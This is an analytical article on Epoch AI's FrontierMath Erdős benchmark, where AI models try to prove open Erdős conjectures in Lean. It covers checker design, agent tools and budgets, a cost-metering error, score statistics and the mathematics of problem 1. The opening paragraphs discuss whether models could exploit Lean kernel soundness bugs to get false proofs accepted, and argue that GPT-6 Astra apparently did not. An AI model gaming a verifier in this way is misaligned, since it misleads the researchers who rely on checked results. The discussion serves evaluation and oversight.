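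The record is less reassuring about models that try to get around the checker. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models in the benchmark, helped find the first of these bugs. OpenAI's internal models found the three that Lean fixed in September, two weeks after Epoch AI published its scores. Epoch AI's kernel had those three flaws during the benchmark run, unless it was a version with early fixes. In both cases, however, people were using the models to look for bugs, which is different from a model finding and exploiting one while working on a mathematical problem.

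The scores suggest that GPT-6 Astra did not do this. A soundness bug that yields a contradiction can be used to prove anything, so it would work equally well on all 68 conjectures. The model resolved #74 in all six of its attempts, but all 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. Each attempt started afresh, but a model that could repeatedly find such a bug on #74 would probably have found it on some of the others. Bloom has also described the mathematical ideas behind all five solutions, which would be hard to do if the proofs relied on a bug.

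False proofs may not stay easy to recognise. A claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture invites close inspection because the conjecture is so famous, but an obscure lemma in a long proof about Sidon sets might not. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists in formal verification bet $256 against each other on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of expert scrutiny. Both expect more soundness bugs.

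### LeanEval and a second kernel

The Lean FRO uses Comparator for its own benchmark, LeanEval, which has a public leaderboard. As in FrontierMath Erdős, a problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission. But in its introduction to the leaderboard, the Lean FRO asks for difficult theorems that usually already have a published proof, because the aim is to test formalization rather than discovery. LeanEval's problems include Fermat's Last Theorem and the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

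Anyone can submit a solution to LeanEval, and submissions have no common budget or harness. A place on the leaderboard therefore confirms that a proof is correct, but not whether a model found it alone or how much finding it cost.

LeanEval's checks are stricter in one respect, because every submission has to pass both Lean's kernel and a second kernel, nanoda, according to Lean's instructions for LeanEval. The benchmark also records which version of Lean it used for each result, so its maintainers can tell which results to recheck if someone discovers a bug. The second kernel is particularly useful because participants may keep an accepted proof private, which prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes.

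Adamczewski and Bloom mention only a replay through Lean's own kernel, and in November Epoch AI's benchmark page still described the procedure that way. Adding nanoda would require installing it and changing one setting in Comparator. Epoch AI could also recheck the proofs it has already accepted with both kernels, using versions that include the September fixes. This would cost very little compared with the $20,000 benchmark run, since checking a finished proof doesn't require running a model.

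## The agent, its tools and its budget

Nearly all the money spent on FrontierMath Erdős goes to searching for proofs, so a model's result depends partly on its tools and budget.

### An attempt from start to finish

A model receives the Lean statement of one conjecture and must prove or disprove it. It repeatedly reasons, uses a tool, reads the output and decides what to do next.

Adamczewski and Bloom give the model a command line, a text editor and a display of how much time and money it has left. From the command line it can compile a draft in Lean, read the error messages and revise. It can also experiment with SageMath, a free system for algebra and number theory, and with Python packages for symbolic algebra, high-precision arithmetic and numerical work. Another package, Pantograph, lets a program send Lean the steps of a proof one at a time. A model might search for a counterexample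 in Python and turn to Lean only after finding one.

The loop comes from Inspect, a testing framework made by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch AI uses a version called deepagent, which also lets the model delegate work, keep notes and maintain a to-do list. UK AISI's documentation, *Deep Agent*, describes a default setup with three helpers, or subagents, which normally run on the same model as the main agent. One gathers information, one makes plans, and one can take on any task with the main agent's tools. Each starts with an empty conversation and returns only a summary, so the main agent could, for example, hand over a lemma without filling its own conversation with failed drafts.

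The notes are useful in long attempts because they stay intact if the software has to shorten the conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Standing instructions tell the model to keep working until it finishes, try a different approach after a failure, and make reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.

If Comparator rejects a proof, the model keeps working until it produces one that Comparator accepts, spends $300, or reaches 72 hours. In the benchmark run, each model gets one attempt per conjecture.

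### A library that ends in 2022

The model has no internet access, so Epoch AI gives it an offline library of 476,000 pure mathematics papers from arXiv, a free online archive of research papers. The papers date from 2022 or earlier. The model can search their LaTeX source, the code used to typeset them, from the command line.

The papers come from proof-pile, a dataset for training language models. Its papers are all in English, according to Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset. The tested models have probably seen many of these papers in training, so the library is most useful for looking up details, such as the exact conditions of a theorem.

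For newer work, a model has to rely on memory. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on 30 April 2026, so the model may remember papers from 2023 to early 2026, but it cannot consult them. It has no access to later results, such as OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May. A mathematician working on the sum–product conjecture (#52) would want to study that disproof, because related techniques settled the version for real numbers.

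The archive opened in 1991, so it also lacks much of the earlier literature, including most of Erdős's papers, although later papers often restate their main results. A model cannot consult Bloom's website, with its references and comments, or download Lean proofs that others have published.

The restrictions also have the benefit of keeping models from looking up newly published solutions to the 68 conjectures. A model with web access could find them, but they can't appear in a library that ends in 2022.

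### OEIS Open

Epoch AI had already tested on easier problems whether the library and the richer agent help. In August 2026, Adamczewski (*OEIS Open*) ran general-purpose models on the 492 conjectures that DeepMind's team had translated into Lean from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. DeepMind had started with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting, suitable for automated proof and not famous. The team then dropped eight for technical reasons.

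One of the conjectures, from 2019, is that 43 is the largest number that uses at most two different digits in every base from 3 upwards. For example, 43 is 1121 in base 3, 223 in base 4, 133 in base 5 and 111 in base 6. A model proved the conjecture for $5 by showing that every number from 289 upwards has three different digits in one of four bases close to its square root, and checking the numbers from 44 to 288 directly.

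The standard agent in this study was a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a budget display. Each model made one attempt per conjecture with a limit of $50. A random subset of 100 conjectures had a limit of $200.

| System | All 492, at $50 | Subset of 100, at $200 | Average cost of a success at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Not run | 44% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not run | 43% | – |
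| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 36–41% | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 36–41% | $6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 29% | $9 |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% | Not run | About $10 |

The last row is DeepMind's own result with its much more elaborate agent. Adamczewski takes the gap as a sign that simple tools are enough. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the agent from that of the model, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after the Gemini model in DeepMind's agent.

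The costs in the table leave out failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures and failed on 345. If every failed attempt used its full $50, the average cost per success, including failures, was about $127. The share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

Some of the successes are also suspect, because Adamczewski used DeepMind's Lean statements without rechecking them. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a discussion on a mailing list for OEIS contributors, Adamczewski advised scepticism about any conjecture settled for less than $5. One conjecture was about all positive integers, but the Lean version also covered 0, and a model disproved it for about $1 using 0 as a counterexample. Another conjecture was that a sequence matches one in a published figure, apart from a shift. The Lean version defined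 the second sequence as a copy of the first, so there was nothing left to prove.

Such cases may be common. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 together resolved 153 conjectures, and the cheapest solution on Adamczewski's list of the 100 most expensive cost $3. At least 53 of the solutions, more than a third, therefore cost $3 or less, well below the $5 threshold.

To test the additions, Adamczewski ran three models on the subset of 100 conjectures in three settings: with the simple agent, deepagent, and the library. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 28% or 29% in every setting, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored between 36% and 41%. Neither addition raised accuracy, but with so few conjectures each score has a standard error of four to five percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

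### Would the additions help with harder problems?

That comparison included only one of the five models in the Erdős benchmark, GPT-5.5. It also tested deepagent and the library separately, while the benchmark uses them together.

The difference in difficulty matters more. Successes in the $50 runs cost $6 to $10 on average, while GPT-6 Astra spent over $200 on each of the two Erdős conjectures it resolved. UK AISI built deepagent for long tasks, where a simple loop can lose track of earlier work, and found it no better than the simple loop on shorter benchmarks. There was also little to look up about the sequence conjectures. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry lists no links or references, whereas most of Bloom's problems have been the subject of papers for decades.

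In DeepMind's comparison on Erdős problems, the elaborate agent saved money on #125 and #138 but not on most of the others, which also suggests that a more elaborate agent may be worth using only on hard problems. The choice of model made a bigger difference. The simple agent solved nine statements with the larger Gemini model, but it solved none of them when Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it with two smaller ones.

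Adamczewski and Bloom kept both additions because future models may make better use of them. That is reasonable, but delegation can add to the cost. With GPT-6 Astra, rereading text from earlier in a conversation costs a tenth as much as reading new text, and a subagent that starts with an empty conversation loses this discount. Delegation can also save money, because it helps keep the main conversation below 272,000 tokens. When a prompt exceeds that length, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half.

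It is still unknown whether the additions help on balance. UK AISI recommends always comparing deepagent with the simple loop. Epoch AI varied the agent's settings in its additional attempts on the Erdős conjectures, but its published results don't show which settings produced which solutions.

### A limit in dollars

Epoch AI limited money rather than tokens or time. Tokens are a poor common unit because some models achieve more with each one. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens. Time depends on server speed, and customers can pay for faster service, as with OpenAI's faster mode for Astra at twice the price.

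Measuring in dollars avoids both problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues used dollars to compare their own agents because other researchers can then see what it would cost to repeat the work, and because the measure also works for agents that combine cheap and expensive models.

The disadvantage is that companies set prices and can change them at any time. The table shows how many output tokens $300 would buy if none of it were spent on input. Real attempts get fewer because input tokens also cost money.

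| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Output tokens for $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 6 million |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | 6 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | 10 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before 21 August | $5 | $30 | 10 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $4 | $20 | 15 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | 30 million |

The price for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from CloudZero (2026), which sells cost-tracking software, and the price for GPT-6 Sol comes from OpenAI. The price cut for GPT-5.6 Sol appears in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the lower price as a promotion lasting until at least 21 November 2026. After the cut, $300 bought 50% more output tokens from the same model. A score on this benchmark therefore depends on token prices when the model was tested, and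 part of any later improvement could come from cheaper tokens.

A cheaper model can also write more tokens on the same budget. Even at its old price, GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 10 million tokens for $300, against up to 6 million for GPT-6 Astra, yet Sol resolved nothing. Giving each model the same budget is the right comparison for someone deciding which one to pay for, but it favours the cheaper model if the aim is to find out which reasons better with the same amount of thinking.

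The 72-hour limit restricts this advantage, because very cheap models run out of time before they can spend their $300. GPT-6 Astra spent about $15 an hour on the conjectures it resolved, so its budget would last about 20 hours and the time limit hardly matters. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much, so if it processed tokens at the same speed, it would have spent only about $216 after 72 hours.

The dollar figures are also list prices, which may differ from what Epoch AI paid. Customers who accept slower processing pay OpenAI half the standard rate, but the benchmark always uses the full rate.

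### The metering error

OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra when Epoch AI tested it, so Epoch AI used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices to enforce the $300 limit. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. Attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572, as Adamczewski and Bloom explain in a footnote.

The real cost was reportedly 1.8 to 2.0 times the metered cost, depending on the mix of tokens. This fits Sol's prices before the August cut, when Astra's input tokens cost twice as much as Sol's and its output tokens 1.67 times as much. After the cut, both would have cost 2.5 times as much.

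A calculation from the ratio suggests that between a quarter and a half of the cost of a failed attempt went on output, or roughly 3 to 5.5 million tokens of reasoning and Lean code. The rest went on input, including rereading earlier parts of the conversation.

Epoch AI later corrected the results by recalculating the cost of every attempt at Astra's actual prices and counting a conjecture as resolved only if the solution had cost at most $300. The meter readings below for the three successes are calculated from the published ratio.

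| Attempt | Real cost | Approximate meter reading | Result in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74, disproved | $218 | $109–121 | Resolved |
| #126, proved | $247 | $124–137 | Resolved |
| #1, disproved | $405 | $203–225 | Not counted |
| Each of the other 65 | $545–572 | $300 | Not resolved |

The run also used far more computing than Epoch AI's reported cost of roughly $20,000 suggests. At list prices, the 65 failed attempts would cost $545 to $572 each, or $35,425 to $37,180 in all. The three successful ones add $870, for a total of about $36,000 to $38,000. The reported figure matches what the run would have cost if every attempt had stopped at $300 of actual spending. It also matches the total on the faulty meter, so it is unclear which Epoch AI meant.

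Leaving out problem #1 was right, because its disproof cost $105 more than the limit and counting it would have allowed GPT-6 Astra a larger budget than the other models had.

The failures are harder to correct. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that an attempt that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with $300. That is true only if the model would have worked the same way with a correct display of its balance. When it had spent $300, the display showed about $140 still available. If it had seen the true balance, it might have abandoned an unpromising idea earlier or started sooner on the Lean version of a finished argument. To keep #1 within $300, it would have needed to cut the cost by about a quarter. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model paced itself by the wrong figure, but they accepted this because they saw discarding the run as the alternative.

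The two successes are more secure, because both cost less than $300 at the correct prices, as did every other solution of #74 and #126 in the additional attempts. A correct balance might have made the model hurry and miss one of them, but the error probably did more to lower its score than to raise it, so it is unlikely to explain why GPT-6 Astra outscored the other four models.

The correction is good enough to support the two successes and the ranking, but not to determine exactly how many conjectures GPT-6 Astra would have resolved with an accurate display. Only a second run could determine that, at a cost of about $20,000 at the intended limit. Epoch AI spent around ten times as much on additional attempts with the same model.

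The problem could also recur. Adamczewski and Bloom's correction is now the general rule on the benchmark's page. If a model's prices are unpublished, Epoch AI recalculates the costs later. This keeps solutions that cost too much out of the score, but it doesn't correct the balance shown to the model during the run. Epoch AI could avoid the problem by asking the model's developer for its planned prices beforehand.

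## Scores, repeated attempts and what the numbers can show

A model's score on FrontierMath Erdős is the number of conjectures it resolves divided by 68, so each conjecture adds about 1.5 percentage points. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra resolved two and scored 3%. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) resolved none.

### The first run and later models

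Astra disproved #74, a conjecture about graphs that are almost bipartite, for $218 in 15 hours of working time. It proved #126, about the primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers, for $247 in 16 hours. Both attempts used most of the $300 budget but less than a quarter of the 72 hours. Astra also disproved #1 during the run, but that solution cost $405, which is over the limit, so it doesn't count. No other attempt by any of the five models produced a verified proof.

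Epoch AI said in September that it would keep evaluating new models as they came out. As of early December 2026, however, neither its written updates nor press coverage appears to give a score for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or any version of Gemini 4. In late November, *AI in math*, Epoch AI's list of its publications on the subject, listed nothing about the benchmark published after the original announcement. Epoch AI also posts scores in a chart on the benchmark page, so it may have tested some of these models without writing about them.

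GPT-6.1 Sol would be a particularly useful model to test. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), it came within one point of Astra on a general index of AI ability, at less than a quarter of the cost per task. Its tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, so it could do far more work for $300. But a strong general score doesn't guarantee success. In the results OpenAI published with Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on a version of the same index, compared with Astra's 61.2, yet it resolved none of the conjectures.

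### How much two successes can establish

Epoch AI's benchmark page uses error bars of one standard error on either side of a score. Anything further is a matter of calculation from the published counts. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* conjectures, the usual formula gives:

```text
p = 2/68 = 0.029
standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)
               = √(0.029 × 0.971 / 68)
               = 0.020
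```

Astra's score is 2.9%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side of a score normally give a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true rate in 95% of such experiments. Here that range would start at −1%, which is impossible. Wilson's method, a standard alternative for small counts, gives roughly 1% to 10%.

The usual formula is even less helpful for the other four models, which had no successes, because it gives a standard error of 0, as if the result were certain. A score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, since a model with a rate of 4.3% would still fail on all 68 conjectures about one time in twenty. A model with a true rate equal to Astra's measured 2.9% would score zero about 13% of the time.

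These calculations treat the 68 conjectures as a random sample from a large pool of similar problems. Bloom picked them by hand, so no such pool really exists. The interval is best used as a rough guide to how Astra might do on another list of the same kind. It doesn't show whether Astra would resolve two of these same 68 if it tried again.

The scores alone also do not show that Astra is better than any particular other model. Suppose that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good. If only one of them resolved a conjecture, it would be equally likely to be either model, and if there were two such conjectures, the same model would resolve both half the time. One model would have to resolve six such conjectures and the other none before the chance of such a one-sided result dropped below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

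Comparing all five models at once helps a little. If the models were equally good and two conjectures were each resolved by only one model, the same model would resolve both 20% of the time, and Astra would resolve both 4% of the time. Someone could use the 4% figure and call the result significant if they had predicted that Astra would win because it was the newest model. If they only noticed afterwards which model had won, the 20% figure applies.

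Epoch AI has been similarly careful with small leads before. When GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4, it had solved one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Epoch AI said the difference was not statistically significant.

### Ten successes in ten attempts

Epoch AI's further attempts with the same pre-release version of Astra provide much better evidence. They don't count towards the score because Epoch AI gave the model larger budgets, varied the agent's settings and tried some conjectures more often than others. The table combines these attempts with the benchmark run.

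| Conjecture | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

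Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It made two to five completed attempts on each of another 56, and all 172 of those attempts failed. On each of the remaining seven, it made only one completed attempt, in the benchmark run, and failed. Overall, 14 of its 199 completed attempts succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom leave out attempts that technical faults cut short.

The results for #74 and #126 show that the benchmark score was not due to luck. Astra resolved both conjectures in every attempt, each time for less than $300. One success on each comes from the benchmark run, which drew attention to these two conjectures, so a fair test of reliability should exclude those two successes. The other eight attempts also all succeeded. If Astra had only a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the probability of eight successes in a row would be 1 in 256.

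After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the model's six disproofs of #74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of #126 also contain three. They caution that whether two proofs are really different is partly a matter of judgement.

This reliability also strengthens the comparison with the other models. The four of them each tried #74 and #126 once, and all eight attempts failed. If each attempt had even a 50% chance of success, the probability of eight failures would again be 1 in 256. As a group, they are almost certainly worse than Astra at these two conjectures.

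The evidence about any single model is weaker, because it rests on two failed attempts. A model with a 50% chance on each conjecture would fail on both 25% of the time. A model with an 80% chance would fail on both only 4% of the time, so GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is probably less reliable on these conjectures than Astra appears to be. Five more attempts by each model on #74 would settle the matter and cost at most about $6,000, less than a third of the cost of one benchmark run.

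Astra also leads on other tests. In September, Epoch AI gave it a score of 170 on its mathematics index, which combines results from several benchmarks, and called this a new record. The scores were closer on Epoch AI's general index, with 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The repeated attempts will also help in judging future models. Epoch AI points out that failing on a conjecture that an earlier model resolved is presumably a sign of weaker mathematical ability. That inference is reasonable for #74 and #126, which Astra resolved every time, but poor for #548 and #571, where Astra failed in two of three attempts.

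### What the failures rule out

Astra's average chance of success on these 56 conjectures was probably below 2% per attempt under the conditions Epoch AI used. If it had been 2%, the probability of failing all 172 attempts would have been only about 3%.

The results are much weaker evidence about any single conjecture. If Astra had an even chance of resolving a particular conjecture on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. There could be one or two such conjectures among the 56, but there cannot be many, because Astra would have resolved at least a few of them.

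Besides the five conjectures Astra solved, 12 more had been solved by 29 October, many of them by proofs that OpenAI released that month. The failures therefore did not show that the conjectures were beyond AI altogether.

### When one attempt in three succeeds

Astra proved #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, in one of three attempts. Taken at face value, that is a success rate of 1/3 per attempt. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With *p* = 1/3, that chance would be 56% for two attempts and 70% for three.

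But three attempts are too few to measure *p* precisely. Wilson's method gives a 95% interval from 6% to 79%, and the two ends lead to very different forecasts.

| Number of attempts | If *p* is 6% | If *p* is 33% | If *p* is 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 33% | 79% |
| 2 | 12% | 56% | 96% |
| 3 | 17% | 70% | 99% |
| 5 | 27% | 87% | over 99% |
| 10 | 47% | 98% | over 99% |

Even this range may be too optimistic, since #548 stands out only because an attempt on it succeeded. Astra made 178 attempts on #548, #571 and the 56 conjectures it never resolved, and two of those attempts succeeded. This could have happened even if all 58 conjectures were equally hard, with about a 1% chance of success per attempt, and Astra resolved #548 and #571 by luck. In that case, Astra would need about 60 attempts to have an even chance of proving #548 again.

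The other possibility is that Astra has a good chance of solving #548 on each attempt, but not most of the 56. This seems more plausible because conjectures differ widely in difficulty, but the counts alone cannot confirm it. Another ten attempts on #548 would probably distinguish the two possibilities. At a true rate of 1/3, at least one attempt would almost certainly succeed, whereas at 1% the chance of that would be about one in ten. The evidence is clearer for #1, where two successes in four attempts would be very unlikely if the chance were only 1% each time.

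### Larger budgets or more attempts

A tester with more money can run longer attempts or more of them. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude from the additional attempts that "spending more finds more". They note that four of the successes cost more than $300 and that #548 and #571 were each solved in only one of three attempts.

The costs in the table of successes give a rough estimate of the effect of the budget alone. With a $200 limit, for instance, four of the six attempts on #74 and two of the four on #126 would have finished. Adding the two fractions gives about 1.2 conjectures expected to be resolved with one attempt at each. The same calculation gives these figures for other limits.

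| Limit per attempt | Expected number resolved, with one attempt per conjecture |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 |
| $200 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 2.0 |
| $400 | 2.3 |
| $700 | 2.9 |
| $1,400 | 3.2 |

The estimate assumes that Astra would have worked the same way under a different limit, although it could see how much of its budget was left. The figures for the larger limits may also be too low, since some failed attempts stopped at well under $700 and might have succeeded with more money. Still, $300 is a sensible limit for Astra, because at $100 it would probably have scored zero, like the other models, and raising the limit to $700 would add only about one conjecture.

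Costs also varied widely between attempts on the same conjecture. The most expensive disproof of #74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest. The two disproofs of #1 cost $405 and $1,384, even though Adamczewski and Bloom believe both use essentially the same argument. An attempt that hits its limit may therefore have been on the way to a proof that another attempt would have found sooner.

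Epoch AI spent about eleven times as much on all its attempts as on the benchmark run, and the number of resolved conjectures rose from two to five of the 68 (2.9% to 7.4%). In the OEIS study, a tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points, about twice the gain on the Erdős conjectures. The comparison is loose because the extra spending on the Erdős conjectures went to a mix of bigger budgets, repeated attempts and tests of different settings. Adamczewski and Bloom would like a systematic study that varies the budget and the number of attempts separately.

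### What a solution costs

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. They suggest that this may be modest for an important open problem. DeepMind's search in May, which covered generally easier problems, had a similar estimated cost per solution.

The cost per solution is as uncertain as the score it is based on. The score's 95% interval of roughly 1% to 10% corresponds to between $3,000 and $37,000 per solution. The cost is also an average over the whole list, so it doesn't predict what the next solution would cost. Spending another $20,000 on a second run with Astra would most likely produce new proofs of the same two results.

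The cost is much higher when the additional attempts are included. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in all, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures resolved.

Nine of Astra's 14 successes were on conjectures that it had resolved in another attempt. These repeats help measure reliability but don't add to the number of conjectures resolved. Counting every success separately lowers the average cost to about $16,000.

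Another reason is that most of the later money went to harder conjectures. A single pass through the list resolved #74 and #126, as well as #1 at slightly over the cost limit. The additional $200,000 therefore produced only two results that the benchmark run had not, #548 and #571, at about $100,000 each. Failures also cost more, because many of the additional attempts had larger budgets.

The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566 in total, about 2% of all spending. If Epoch AI had known beforehand which five conjectures Astra could resolve, and every attempt had gone as well as the cheapest success, it would have spent $1,586. Almost all the money went on failed attempts, and this is likely to be true of any search through open problems as long as nobody can tell in advance which ones a model can solve.

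The $10,000 average is a fair estimate for someone who runs Astra once on a fresh list of similar problems and doesn't mind which ones it solves. The $100,000 average is a better guide for someone who wants more results from a list Astra has already been through, but it is very rough because it is based on only two new results.

### Three conjectures about one problem

Three of the 68 conjectures are about the Hadwiger–Nelson problem (#508), which distorts the score because each conjecture has equal weight. A model that found the exact number of colours could gain 4.4 percentage points, while a model that ruled out one value would gain 1.5.

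Counting the three conjectures separately makes no practical difference at present. If they counted as one, Astra would have resolved 2 out of 66, or 3.0% instead of 2.9%. The effect would be larger if a model solved Hadwiger–Nelson (#508). A successor that solved it along with #74 and #126 would score 5 out of 68, or 7.4%, for three problems. If #508 counted as a single conjecture, the score would be 3 out of 66, or 4.5%.

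Links between conjectures also make the standard error too small, because the formula assumes that success on one is independent of success on another. The seven problems about Sidon sets could have a similar effect.

The number of colours might also turn out to be independent of the usual axioms. At least two of the three values would then remain possible, and the conjectures about them could never be resolved. The highest achievable score would be 66 out of 68 (97%) if one value could still be excluded, and 65 (96%) if none could. This limit would matter only for a model that had resolved nearly all the other problems, not for one at 3%.

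### The same models on FrontierMath Tier 4

Astra scored 3% on a list that leaves out the easier Erdős problems. Earlier attempts had similar success rates, such as the 1–2% that The Decoder reported in January and the 2.5% of DeepMind's agent in May, but they covered whatever problems were open or available in Lean.

Scores on Tier 4 of the older FrontierMath, whose problems can take specialists weeks, show how the same models do on a different test. The Tier 4 scores below are from OpenAI's results for Astra, except GPT-5.5's score, which is from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

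| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 0% |

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, so the test went from very hard to nearly solved within months. OpenAI has many of the problems and their solutions, so its own models' scores should be treated with some caution. But this can't be the main explanation for the rise, because Anthropic's models also reached 88%.

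Several differences between the tests contribute to the gap of about 95 points. At least one mathematician has already found the answer to each Tier 4 problem, while an Erdős conjecture may need an idea that nobody has had. A model only has to give the right answer on Tier 4, and can reach it by a calculation or an argument with gaps, but on the Erdős benchmark it must write a complete proof in Lean for no more than $300. The scores don't separate the effect of harder mathematics from the effect of having to formalize the proof.

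Epoch AI summed up the first results by calling AI breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon". It limited this conclusion to its own agent and budget. A system with a larger budget, or one that could submit proofs in ordinary mathematical language, might have done considerably better.

The two tests are sensitive to different levels of ability. GPT-5.5 and the Claude models differ by about 13 points on Tier 4, but all of them score zero on the Erdős benchmark. A model better than Astra could outscore it by at most 2.4 points on Tier 4, but could resolve up to 66 more conjectures on the Erdős benchmark. A successor that also resolved #74 and #126 would need to resolve six more conjectures for its lead to be statistically significant with one run of each model. Its score would then be 8 out of 68, or about 12%.

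## The solutions in number theory: problems 1 and 126

Two of the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved, #1 and #126, concern sums of members of a finite set of whole numbers. Astra disproved #1 and proved #126.

### How small can the largest member be?

Problem #1 is about sum-distinct sets, whose subsets all have different sums. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has as many members as {1, 2, 4, 8} but a smaller maximum. These are the sums of the 16 subsets of each set:

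```text
{1, 2, 4, 8}    0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15
{3, 5, 6, 7}    0  3  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 18 21
```

Erdős conjectured that the largest member, *N*, is always at least a positive constant times 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of members.

DeVos (2007) states the conjecture in an equivalent form, that a sum-distinct set of numbers up to *N* has at most log₂ *N* + *C* members, for some fixed *C*. The powers of two give log₂ *N* + 1 members, so the conjecture means that no sum-distinct set can be larger than this by more than a fixed number of members.

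Erdős called problem 1 "perhaps my first serious problem" and dated it to 1931, when he was 18. Adamczewski and Bloom say it was probably the oldest of his problems still open. He offered $500 for a proof or disproof (Hasratyan and Ruszinkó, 2026, *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem*).

### Lower bounds from counting and variance

A simple count gives a lower bound on *N*. The 2ⁿ sums are different whole numbers between 0 and the total of all members, which is at most *nN*. So *nN* + 1 must be at least 2ⁿ, which means *N* is at least (2ⁿ − 1)/*n*.

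This is wasteful because most sums lie close to the middle of the range. Variance, a measure of how far values spread around their average, takes account of this. Suppose one chooses a subset by tossing a fair coin for each member. Gu (2025), in *A Generalisation on Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem*, counts a member *a* as +*a*/2 if it is in the subset and as −*a*/2 if it is not. The result, *X*, is the subset's sum minus half the total, so its average is 0. The coin tosses are independent, so the members' contributions to the variance simply add up:

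```text
variance of X = (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) / 4  ≤  n × N² / 4
```

But *X* also has 2ⁿ equally likely values, and any two of them are at least 1 apart. The variance of such values is smallest when they are exactly 1 apart, and it is then (4ⁿ − 1)/12. Combining the two facts gives the stronger bound:

```text
n × N² / 4  ≥  (4ⁿ − 1) / 12

N  ≥  √((4ⁿ − 1) / (3n))  ≈  0.58 × 2ⁿ / √n
```

The divisor is now √*n* instead of *n*. The bound is still not exact, as the powers of two show. Their sums are consecutive, so they have the smallest possible variance, but the first line of the calculation treats every power as if it were as large as *N*, and most are far smaller.

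Erdős and Leo Moser published a bound of this type in the 1950s, with the constant 1/4 instead of 0.58. Later work raised the constant to √(2/π), or about 0.80, but nobody has replaced √*n* with anything smaller.

*A bandwidth refinement of the Erdős distinct subset sums bound* (Costa and Della Fiore, 2026) gives a short argument that is better for small sets. It places all 2ⁿ subsets in a row, in order of their sums. Adding one member to a subset raises its sum by at most *N*, so it moves the subset at most *N* places along the row. L. H. Harper proved in 1966 that in every ordering of the subsets, some two that differ by a single member are at least *H* places apart. Here *H* is the sum of the first *n* terms of the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 20, 35, 70, 126, ..., which are the middle entries in the rows of Pascal's triangle. Therefore *N* is at least *H*. For four members *H* is 1 + 1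 + 2 + 3 = 7, which proves that {3, 5, 6, 7} has the smallest possible maximum.

The table compares the bounds for sets of ten numbers.

| Argument | *N* must be at least |
|---|---|
| Counting | 103 |
| Variance, as above | 187 |
| Dubroff, Fox and Xu (2021) | 252 |
| Costa and Della Fiore | 274 |
| True minimum, from a computer search in 2025 | 309 |

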